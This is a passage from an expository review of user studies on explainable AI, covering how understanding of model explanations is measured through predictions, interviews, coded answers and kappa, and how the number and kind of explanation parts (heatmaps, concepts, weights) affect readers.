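| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. The rise in confidence was statistically significant but small, a fifth of a point, and the figures combine text and heatmaps. Nobody got a third try without an explanation, so some of the rise may have come from looking at the puzzle again.

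In a second study, 100 students solved similar puzzles in five groups. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and whether the answer came with text, a heatmap or a set of probabilities made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students who read its text found the right answer 16.2% of the time, while those who saw probabilities found it 37.5% of the time. Cohen, Feng and Bloch reported in an earlier version that text explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from AI errors. The revised analysis does not support so strong a claim, because the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

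The third study had the opposite result. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also recovered from more of its errors, though still fewer than half, and gave the highest ratings for understanding and clarity, so ratings and performance agreed.

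It is hard to say why the studies differ. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, but the studies also used different AI models and explanations. A fluent explanation also doesn't always raise confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were almost equally confident whether they read about the AI's uncertainty (5.78 on a seven-point scale), read about its verdict (5.70) or read no explanation (5.78).

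All of these experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, which is different from understanding the AI. A student who reads a good argument about a logic question may learn the answer from it and still have no idea when the AI will be wrong. Baer and colleagues' participants, by contrast, only had to predict the AI.

### Right predictions from a wrong rule

Prediction tests can also overstate understanding. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' experiment who predicted at least 16 of 20 answers from correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Hoffman and colleagues cite an older example, in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

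The original husky classifier, which also answered "wolf" for light backgrounds, shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 20 photographs, of which 9 show snow, 9 show dark grass and 2 show pale sand. An owner who believes that only snow matters will get the 18 snow and grass photographs right and score .90. That would have been an excellent score in Baer and colleagues' experiment, but the owner's rule is wrong and would score 0 on a test with only pale sand. To expose such mistakes, the researcher has to choose cases in which the likely wrong rules and the right one give different answers.

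The opposite error also occurs. With the 85% heatmaps, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule scored below .8. Some may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but looked at the wrong part of the curve because the highlighting was slightly off. These people understood the rule, but the explanations of individual cases were not good enough for them to apply it.

Some of these mismatches may come from how people described the rule or how researchers coded the descriptions, rather than from the predictions. An abstract pattern in a curve is hard to put into words, so a person may have learned the right rule and described it badly. The coders could also have counted a brief mention of "peaks" as correct when the person understood little else. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting predictions with a confidence rating and the person's reasons, because performance on one kind of test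 may not match performance on another.

### What result would settle the matter?

The existing evidence favours the view that understanding is an ability. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people with the worst heatmaps believed that they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict. But the experiment used only one simulated AI and one kind of explanation, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the LSAT study shows that ratings can agree with performance.

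A more decisive experiment would use a model that, like the snow classifier, follows a known rule that sometimes gives wrong answers. Participants would read a true explanation, a false one, or none, and the explanations would be written in either polished or clumsy prose. Everyone would rate their understanding, predict the model's answers in cases where the likely rules give different answers, and state the rule. Later, they would do a task that depends on understanding the model, such as deciding which photographs it should not handle. Baer and colleagues propose part of this design, varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

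If readers' ratings forecast success at the later task as well as their predictions did, researchers could reasonably use the questionnaire, which is much cheaper. If readers rated well-written false explanations above badly written true ones and then failed the later task, the ratings would be measuring writing quality rather than understanding. Predictions would also be a doubtful measure of understanding if people who predicted well from a wrong rule did no better at the later task than people who had guessed.

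The purpose of an explanation often determines which measure matters, even though no experiment can decide whether the word "understand" should also cover the feeling of understanding. CK needed to contest the decision about her phone contract. She could have rated "equal weighting" as perfectly clear and still had no information she could use to contest it.

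## What interviews, descriptions and open answers reveal about understanding

A prediction score can show that a reader misunderstood an explanation, but rarely how, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Suppose the husky's owner sees a heatmap with a red patch over the snow, then predicts that the classifier will also label the dog "wolf" on a lawn. The owner may think red marks what the classifier ignored, or may have read the colours correctly but decided that snow only made the dog's outline easier to see. A better legend would correct the first mistake but not the second.

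In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks every participant the same prepared questions and follows up on their answers. If a participant calls a heatmap clear, for example, the interviewer can ask what the red means. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they read an explanation, and the researcher does little except remind them to keep talking. This can reveal a misreading before the participant corrects or forgets it, although talking may also change how people approach the task.

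In a description task, people write down what an explanation shows or what rule they think the model follows. In a staged questionnaire, they answer questions about each step of the explanation, for example whether the highlighted area is snow, then whether the snow helps to explain the label "wolf". Researchers can also add an open question to a rating. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated how well they understood the steps an AI agent had taken to analyse data, then explained their rating in their own words.

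### Coding the answers

Before researchers can compare open answers, they have to code them, which means attaching short labels, or codes, such as "thinks red means unimportant". They read a sample of the answers, draft a list of codes and write a codebook that explains when to use each one. They then apply the codebook to all the answers and group related codes into broader themes.

Two coders may read the same answer differently. If the owner writes "it looked at the bottom of the picture", one coder might count that as naming the snow and another might not. Researchers often have two people code the same answers separately to check how far they agree. The two coders in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) each coded 20% of the answers and reached at least 90% agreement. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index,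 which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either.

Raw agreement makes coding look more reliable than it is, because two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To estimate p_e, researchers multiply the share of answers to which one coder gave a code by the share to which the other coder gave it, then add up these products for all the codes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

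In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, the coders agreed on 86.5% of the descriptions, and kappa was .745. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{.865 - .745}{1 - .745} = \frac{.120}{.255} \approx .47$$

The coders would have agreed on about 47% of the descriptions by chance. Their actual agreement was 39.5 percentage points higher, which is about three quarters of the 53-point improvement that was possible.

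The same raw agreement is weaker evidence of reliable coding when both coders use one label most of the time. If two coders each label 90% of the descriptions "wrong rule" and 10% "right rule", their expected chance agreement is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1, or .82, so a raw agreement of 86.5% gives a kappa of only .25.

Lower raw agreement can also produce a similar kappa. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), two coders sorted 173 points that participants had found unclear in descriptions of software. They agreed on 76.28%, with a kappa of .72. This version of kappa assumes that a guessing coder would choose every category equally often, and the figures imply a chance agreement of only about 15%. Agreement varied widely by category and was 88% for privacy and security but 0% for the user interface, which had only two items.

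The coders in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reached at least "substantial" agreement (by a common convention, a kappa between .61 and .80) in three of four rounds but only "moderate" agreement in the other, probably because the answers in that round were more open-ended. So the questions that give participants the most freedom may produce the answers that are hardest to code. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the coders understood the participants, since both coders may have misread an answer in the same way.

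### Twenty users of a bird-identification app

In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues (not the team that developed TCAV) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They recruited through Twitter and through online groups for birders and for people interested in AI, and chose participants whose knowledge of birds and of AI ranged from almost none to professional. Each interview took about an hour by video call.

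The interviewers showed each participant three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that even experienced birders might make, and one was a mistake that people would not make. They had prepared four kinds of explanation for each identification and introduced them in random order. They asked what participants liked and disliked, what they would improve, whether they wanted the explanation in the app, and how much it helped them understand the AI's reasoning.

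| Form | What participants saw | Common praise | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The photo with important regions in red | Intuitive, can reveal a mistake | Too coarse, doesn't say why a region matters |
| Examples | Training photos that the model considers similar | Easy to understand | Doesn't say which features matter |
| Concepts | Named features, such as "long beak", with numbers | Resembles how birders identify birds | Features too general, numbers confusing |
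| Prototypes | Boxes on the photo, matched to parts of other photos | Resembles how birders think, and is visual | Cluttered, some matches ambiguous |

Fourteen of the 20 chose prototypes as a favourite. Participants said that birders also think about birds and teach each other part by part, and they liked seeing each part marked on their own photo. Many liked concepts for similar reasons, but some wanted more specific terms, such as "wingbars". One participant could not tell whether a score of 1.7 was good.

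Participants agreed that explanations based on examples were easy to understand, yet many found them uninformative, and one said that this form "tells you nothing". These participants understood the explanation but learned little about how the model had identified the bird. A high clarity rating would have been accurate, but a designer who relied on it would have missed this problem.

The interviews also showed that curiosity reported in a survey did not always mean participants would make much effort to find answers. The survey listed questions people might have about the app's AI, and for every question, most or all participants said they knew the answer or were curious about it. When the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half indicated that they would not go far out of their way. But all 20 wanted information that would help them use the app, such as when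 to trust an identification or how to take a better photograph.

These results are good evidence of what the participants wanted, but weaker evidence of what they would have understood. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they used mock-up explanations and told the participants so. Nobody could check whether a participant had understood the app correctly. The results may also depend on how the researchers drew each mock-up. Many participants complained that the heatmaps only highlighted the bird, but a finer heatmap might have picked out the white eyebrow that distinguishes one kind of wren from another.

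The interviewers also introduced each form with a sentence on how to read it, for instance that the red regions were the model's evidence, so the interviews could not show whether people would have misread the colours on their own, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants apparently did. People who join birding groups already enjoy comparing wings and beaks, so explanations built from parts may appeal to them more than to someone whose bank has refused them a loan.

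Two of the researchers drafted the codebook from five transcripts, the whole team refined it, and one researcher then coded all the interviews. The team chose not to calculate agreement between coders, arguing that it adds little rigour when a team has worked out its interpretation together. That is reasonable for a broad theme that the researchers present as their own interpretation, such as the participants' wish to collaborate with the AI. It is less satisfactory where the paper lists which participants held a particular view, because readers cannot tell whether a second coder would have produced the same list.

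Several of the same researchers have since studied interactive explanations. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with explanations that users cannot manipulate: too much information, a gap between pixels and their meaning, and little opportunity to explore.

### Finding the step where readers get lost

An interview can uncover a misunderstanding that nobody expected, but 20 interviews are too few to estimate reliably how common it is. A staged questionnaire is better for that. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used one in *LLEXICORP* to test a language model's explanations of an image classifier.

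The system finds the five channels, or internal pattern detectors, that contributed most to a prediction. It collects images that strongly activate each channel, and the language model describes what each set of images has in common. The language model then explains where that concept appears in the photograph and how it relates to the label, and combines the five explanations into a summary.

In one example from the paper, the language model described a channel as "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" because the channel's example images showed things like matchsticks. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the same channel responded to French fries, and the language model explained that fries often come with cheeseburgers. A reader could accept the description of the matchsticks and see that fries have a similar shape, but still doubt that this helps to explain the label.

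Twenty-one volunteers judged explanations for eight photographs, which the researchers had sampled at random. For each concept, the volunteers answered "agree", "not sure" or "disagree" to four statements:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept describes a pattern common to the example images | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas of the photograph | 61% | 13% | 26% |
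| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| The explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 15% | 21% |

The volunteers had the most trouble matching the description to the highlighted part of the photograph. A single question about usefulness would have given a result of 65% without revealing this problem. For the most important concept, 85% agreed that the description fitted the highlighted areas, compared with 52% to 58% for each of the four less important concepts.

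The share of answers in which volunteers found the explanation useful rose to 74% when they accepted the pattern, and to 89% when they also accepted the highlighted areas. Kůr and colleagues conclude that locating the concept clearly is a critical bottleneck. They may be right, but the percentages don't prove that failure at one step caused failure at the next, because agreeable volunteers would tend to accept every statement and easy photographs would get favorable answers at every step.

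The same figures imply that when volunteers did not accept both the pattern and the highlighted areas, they still found the explanation useful about a third of the time. Some may have had good reasons, but it is hard to see how people could learn much about a prediction from an explanation if they did not accept its description of the picture. This is another reason to be careful with usefulness ratings.

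Volunteers rated the summary helpful in 75% of answers, but more helpful than the separate descriptions in only 33%. On that comparison, they were unsure in 35% of answers and disagreed in 33%. However, they had just read all five descriptions, so the summary gave them little new information. A reader who saw only the summary might value it more, or might not notice that one of the concepts was in the wrong place.

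All the questions had fixed answers, and the volunteers judged descriptions they had not written. Recognising a suitable description is easier than producing one. Participants in Ghorbani and colleagues' study, for instance, could tell which image patches belonged together but often chose different words for them.

### Describing a feature and then finding it

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a description and then use it. They studied sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a vision model's activations as a long list of features, usually with only a small share active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing a person can name.

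Participants first saw five photographs that strongly activated one feature. A grid divided each photograph into 16 squares, and a number on each square showed whether the feature's response was low (0), medium (1) or high (2). Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then saw ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five random ones, and marked every square with the response they expected. They did this for two features. The task is in effect a prediction test for one small part of a model, and the written description helps interpret the score.

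Most people correctly described one feature as responding to branches and the other as responding to water, but they found the marking much harder. The average correlation between their marks and the true responses was .51 for branches and .63 for water, where 1 would be perfect.

The descriptions suggest some reasons. One participant could see the difference between 0 and 1 for the water feature but not between 1 and 2. Another said the branch feature might relate to the bird's habitat or size, and a third wrote only "background/tree". A coder could reasonably give all three descriptions some credit, but people with these ideas would mark different squares.

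In six of the 20 new photographs, the feature did not respond anywhere. Seven participants recognised all or almost all of these cases, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that these participants had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that how specifically people describe a feature may be a better sign of their understanding than whether they use the right word.

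The study began with 21 people. The researchers removed five, nearly a quarter of the sample, because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". This was defensible because the researchers wanted to compare human answers with a language model's, and careless answers would have spoiled the comparison. But some of the five may have tried and failed to see what the photographs had in common, and removing them makes the features look easier to understand than they were.

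The choice of features has a similar effect. From a list of 12,288, the researchers picked two that almost anyone can name, branches and water. They also asked participants for the concept that the feature responded to, which encourages people to find one even if the feature responds to several unrelated things. The results are therefore weak evidence about the other 12,286 features.

A larger selection would have taken many more hours of work. Participants spent 25 minutes on average on two features, and at that pace one person would need about 2,560 hours to work through the whole list. This helps explain why researchers want language models to do the work.

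### Choosing what to ask, and whom

A study of twenty people can be enough to discover a misunderstanding, because one clear case proves that it exists. A larger study can then measure how common it is. But researchers first have to decide which kinds of failure matter, which depends on the explanation's purpose.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale. Participants rated them separately for different uses of an explanation. Two of the criteria were comprehensibility, meaning that the explanation is easy to understand, and faithfulness:

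| Use of the explanation | Comprehensibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing what a system can do | 4.24 | 4.10 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.19 | 4.24 |
| Making a decision with the AI's help | 4.07 | 4.22 |
| Improving the model (experts only) | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | 3.72 | 4.31 |
| Auditing the model | 3.60 | 4.66 |

The experts' comments help explain the pattern. One wrote that comprehensibility could be lower for someone adjusting a system, who "has time to stop and think for a while". Unlike someone trying out a new app, an auditor may accept a difficult explanation if it is more faithful. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state the intended use and test the criteria that matter most for it. They criticise studies that ask which of two explanations is "better" without telling participants what the explanation is for.

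Consistency with what the reader already knows about the subject, the criterion closest to plausibility, ranked tenth of the 12 overall. This is evidence against Pinto and Paquette's requirement that an explanation be plausible, but only mild evidence, because people may react more strongly to an implausible explanation than they expect to. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions about imagined tasks may not match behaviour in real ones.

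In 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design experiments that others could reuse. Their report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), recommends measuring both what people believe they understand and what they actually understand, and asking how confident they are in each answer, so that researchers can see whether that confidence is justified. One participant, Timo Speith, proposed that studies should also distinguish between understanding an explanation, an output and a model. This distinction matters in cases like Merlin, whose users found the examples easy to read but uninformative.

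Stumpf and colleagues also advise against adding up the answers to different questions. A total score would have hidden differences between the tasks in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested explanations of recommendations made to groups. Participants did best at spotting errors, but those questions had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. They did worst on questions about what would have changed a recommendation, which took nearly two minutes each, compared with less than one minute for the other tasks.

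The Dagstuhl report recommends checking that an explanation is faithful before showing it to people. Otherwise, a reader who predicts wrongly may have misunderstood a faithful explanation or correctly understood an unfaithful one. Baer and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had set the accuracy of each heatmap themselves. The Dagstuhl report also calls for a comparison group that sees no explanation.

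The right participants can be hard to find. For a system that helps decide which patient gets an intensive-care bed, the report proposes recruiting nurses, because others could not interpret the explanations properly. For a hiring system, online participants could play job applicants, but it would be harder for them to play hiring managers. The planned hiring study also includes an open question about what other information would have helped, since the answers could point to something the researchers had not thought to explain.

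## How many parts can a reader use?

A reader may misunderstand an explanation because it has too many parts to keep track of, or because it leaves out a part that mattered. People who favor short explanations worry about the first problem because working memory, which briefly holds what a person is thinking about, is limited. Those who favor detail worry that readers may guess at what was left out and get a false picture of the model.

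The argument from working memory goes back to 1956, when the psychologist George Miller (not the Miller who surveyed research on explanation) argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But an item can be a group that the person recognises as one thing. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

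Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the same idea to explanations, using the term "cognitive chunks." A person who knows what snow looks like can take in thousands of white pixels as one chunk. They also suggest that an explanation could define a new chunk and then build on it, which might reduce how much the reader has to process at once.

George Miller's limit doesn't directly set a maximum length for an explanation, because a reader can look back at one that stays on the screen. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) also questions the conventional wisdom that simpler rule-based models are more interpretable than complex ones.

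### A bedroom in 37 parts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a weighted list of 37 concepts explains why a network labelled a photograph "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 points, sky adds 1.3, a sofa takes away 1.3, and so on down to a flower, which takes away 0.1. To use the list, a reader checks which concepts appear in the photograph and adds up their weights.

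Suppose that a photograph shows a bed, a sofa and some sky through a window, and nothing else on the list. Its score for "bedroom" is:

$$4.2 + 1.3 - 1.3 = 4.2$$

A reader who overlooks the sofa gets a total of 5.5 for "bedroom". Whether this mistake changes the reader's prediction depends on the scores for other labels. If the photograph scores 5 for "living room", the reader will wrongly predict "bedroom" instead of "living room". Overlooking a clock, which is worth only 0.3, would seldom change the prediction.

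This seems to be a good reason to cut the small weights, although they can add up. Fourteen of the 37 concepts add or take away 0.3 points or less, and each is one more thing to look for. But a photograph with a curtain, a chandelier, a table and a wall loses 1.2 points for those four, almost as much as it would lose for a sofa. A reader with a shortened list would not know about those four concepts.

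### Ticking off 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested lists of different lengths on 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph, a set of concepts with tick boxes, and a weighted list for each of four possible scenes. They ticked the concepts they could see while software updated each scene's total, then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

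| What participants saw | People | Photographs each | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 10 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 10 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 5 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 10 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The column for concepts recognised gives the percentage of a photograph's concepts that participants ticked. It fell by 15 percentage points between the shortest and longest lists, even though the researchers had halved the number of photographs for the 32-concept group because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

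The times show no sudden limit. Each extra concept added about 1.3 seconds between 8 and 16 concepts, and about 1.2 seconds between 16 and 32. People seem to have worked through the longer lists at a steady pace but missed more.

Length may not be the only reason people missed more concepts in the longer lists. One of the 32-concept lists included an ashcan, an awning and a pedestal, which are easier to overlook than a wall or the sky. Volunteers in a 2025 study by Kůr and colleagues also had more trouble matching the less important concepts to a photograph. A fairer test would put the same eight concepts into lists of 8, 16 and 32, and compare how often people found those eight.

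Accuracy stayed near 64% whatever the length of the list, compared with 25% for guessing among four scenes. This figure measures how well people spotted objects, so it is weak evidence of how well they reasoned with the explanations. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues had software add up the scores from each participant's ticks, and they counted the scene with the highest total as the answer instead of the participant's own guess. They also chose photographs for which ticking every object correctly would give the right scene.

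Accuracy may have held steady because the concepts people missed in the longer lists, such as the clock in the bedroom, had small weights. The lead over example photographs was only three to five points. With 25 people in most groups and standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. A chart showed them that longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the upper limit is 32 concepts, well below the hundreds that some methods use.

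That limit is based on people's preferences, since nobody tried the ticking task with 64 concepts. People may also have valued a short list more because they had just spent several minutes ticking boxes. The researchers acknowledge that a developer debugging a model might accept a longer list.

### Longer rules and new terms

Two earlier sets of experiments used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, to compare ways of making an explanation more complex. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote rules about the food and medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The 600 participants saw facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

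Lage and colleagues, largely the same team, recruited 900 people and added two tasks. Participants also had to work out a recommendation themselves, and to say whether a recommendation would go from right to wrong, or wrong to right, if one fact about the alien were different.

Some of the rules used a newly defined concept. For example, one line might define "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and a later rule would specify what a windy alien should eat. Both teams call such a concept a cognitive chunk, a narrower use of the term than Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Other versions of the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time instead of using the word "windy".

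The table gives the estimated change in seconds per answer, counting only correct answers. The first figure in each pair is for food and the second for medicine.

| Change to the rules | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
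| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| Spelling out new concepts instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts slowed people more than any other addition in both sets of experiments. Repeating a condition slowed them much less, and in the 2019 experiments the effect was not statistically significant. A count that treats all parts alike would therefore be a poor estimate of how hard an explanation is to use.

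People were faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when the rules referred to it by name. Both teams had expected names to save time, in line with Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestion. One likely reason for the result is that readers have to look up a name's meaning on a second line.

This result is more relevant to explanations that introduce their own vocabulary, such as "unit 31" for a pattern inside a network, because participants had to learn that "windy" meant coughing. It probably doesn't apply to a word like "snow", which the husky's owner already understands.

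The extra parts had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect, which they attribute to telling participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations took longer to answer questions about. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy in the medicine version fell with extra lines but rose with extra concepts, perhaps because harder material made people more careful.

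Both teams also dropped anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. The results therefore come from readers who could already follow such rules, and they don't show how many others would have been unable to follow a longer list.

### Two features or eight

The most direct evidence for keeping explanations short comes from experiments on apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a model that estimated the selling prices of New York City apartments by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while for others the model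 was a black box.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prices for the ten typical apartments in the main test. Only the presentation of the model differed. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants including a group without a model, people guessed what price the model would give. Their average errors were:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
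|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the weights helped people predict the output of the two-feature model. It didn't help with the eight-feature model, and the people who saw that model's weights made larger errors than any other group. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the national average.

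Although the simple, visible model was easier to predict, participants who saw it followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have estimated selling prices more accurately if they had followed the model more closely.

The visible weights also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. In a later experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated this difference.

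Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants failed to notice the odd layout because they were overloaded with information. That is plausible, but the comparison combined the two- and eight-feature versions and contrasted only visible with hidden weights. It shows that detail can distract people, but it doesn't show whether eight weights distract them more than two.

### When a short explanation leaves too much out

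The best-known evidence for detail comes from a much smaller study. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a program that recommended songs and gave 17 people different explanations of its choices on paper. They varied soundness, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. (The completeness of Integrated Gradients is a different property.)

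One group got explanations that were high in both qualities, and another got explanations that were medium in both. The other two groups' explanations were high in one quality and low in the other. Each group had four people, except the medium group, which had five. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

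Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to be the best compromise and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. People with highly complete explanations named an average of 4.6 features that the program did not use, compared with 6.3 for the others.

The group whose explanations were accurate and detailed but incomplete had some of the worst scores. In the group whose explanations were complete but oversimplified, three people gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One of them could not understand why the explanations kept listing only loudness.

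These results support the claim that readers guess at what an explanation leaves out, but groups of four or five are too small to show how large the effect is. Participants also had up to two hours and a researcher who kept asking them questions, so they had more time and more reason to study the explanations than most users of a music app would.

The fullest explanations also included a flow chart of the whole recommendation process, which the medium group did not get. Few people consulted the chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Lacking the chart may have hurt the medium group more than having fewer parts overall.

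Complete explanations did not stop participants from guessing either. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing all the features it could use. Readers may need to be told explicitly that nothing else affected the decision.

### Does any number generalise?

No single maximum number of parts fits both Ramaswamy and colleagues' study and the apartment experiment. The easiest concept list in the first study had eight parts, and so did the hardest model to predict in the second. The kinds of parts differed, and so did what people had to do with them. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people looked for eight objects while software added up the weights. In the apartment experiment, they had to combine eight weights and eight measurements themselves.

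In the experiments on aliens, the task could matter a lot even when the rules stayed the same. Lage and colleagues' estimates imply that lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds to response times. In the same experiment, asking people whether a change to the alien's situation would matter, rather than for a recommendation, added 14 to 21 seconds and made them less accurate.

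Readers' needs also vary with their task. In Liao and colleagues' survey, experts and online workers rated completeness at 3.45 out of 5 for someone assessing what a system can do, but at 4.28 for someone auditing a model. They rated compactness, or giving only necessary information, at 3.58 for the first reader and 2.84 for the auditor.

The evidence therefore suggests that the number of parts a reader can use depends on what the reader must do with each one. George Miller's limit of seven items could still matter when people have to remember an explanation after putting it away, though none of these studies tested that. For example, the husky's owner can easily repeat "mostly snow, a little ear shape" to a colleague the next day, but probably could not repeat 32 weights.

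A single experiment could separate the effect of the number of parts from the effect of the task. It would use one model with known weights and explain it with lists of 4, 8, 16 or 32 concepts, all equally easy to spot. One group of readers would tick the concepts while software added up the weights, another would add up the weights themselves with the list in view, and a third would predict the model's labels after the list was taken away. The test would use only photographs for which every list gives the right label, so that longer lists would not be more faithful than shorter ones.

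If accuracy began to fall at the same length in all three groups, designers could adopt that length as a general limit. If people who only ticked boxes did well with 32 concepts while those who did the sums struggled with 8, the limit would depend on the task. Testing readers on a second set of photographs, where the concepts left out of the short lists change the label, would show how much readers lose by not seeing those concepts.

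## Do concepts help readers more than heatmaps?

Explanations with eight weighted parts were easy to use in one study and hard in another, so counting parts can't settle whether an explanation should use pixels or concepts. A direct test would explain the same classifier to some people with heatmaps and to others with concepts, then compare how well each group predicts its decisions. Most researchers have instead tested heatmaps against no explanation, concepts against a simple display of examples, or explanations of two different models against each other.

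### Three tasks for heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to find out when heatmaps help. After removing uncooperative participants, they had about 240 people for each of three tasks, split into eight groups of about 30. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and did this three times. Six of the groups also saw heatmaps while studying, and each of these groups had a different heatmap method. Nobody saw a heatmap while predicting, because a heatmap can give away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier.

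Another group saw no explanations. The last group, a control, saw maps that software made without using the classifier, highlighting whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture. If any coloured map made people look harder and predict better, this group would have improved too.

The researchers calculated a usefulness score for each group, where K is the number of pictures studied so far:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

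A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the first husky and wolf session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people who had studied no explanations, so the score was 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The next two sessions gave 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall score was 1.34.

The husky and wolf task used a network that relied on the background. Half of its answers were wrong, so a person who only named the animal would have scored 50%. In the second task, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large image collection. A standard network often confused the two species.

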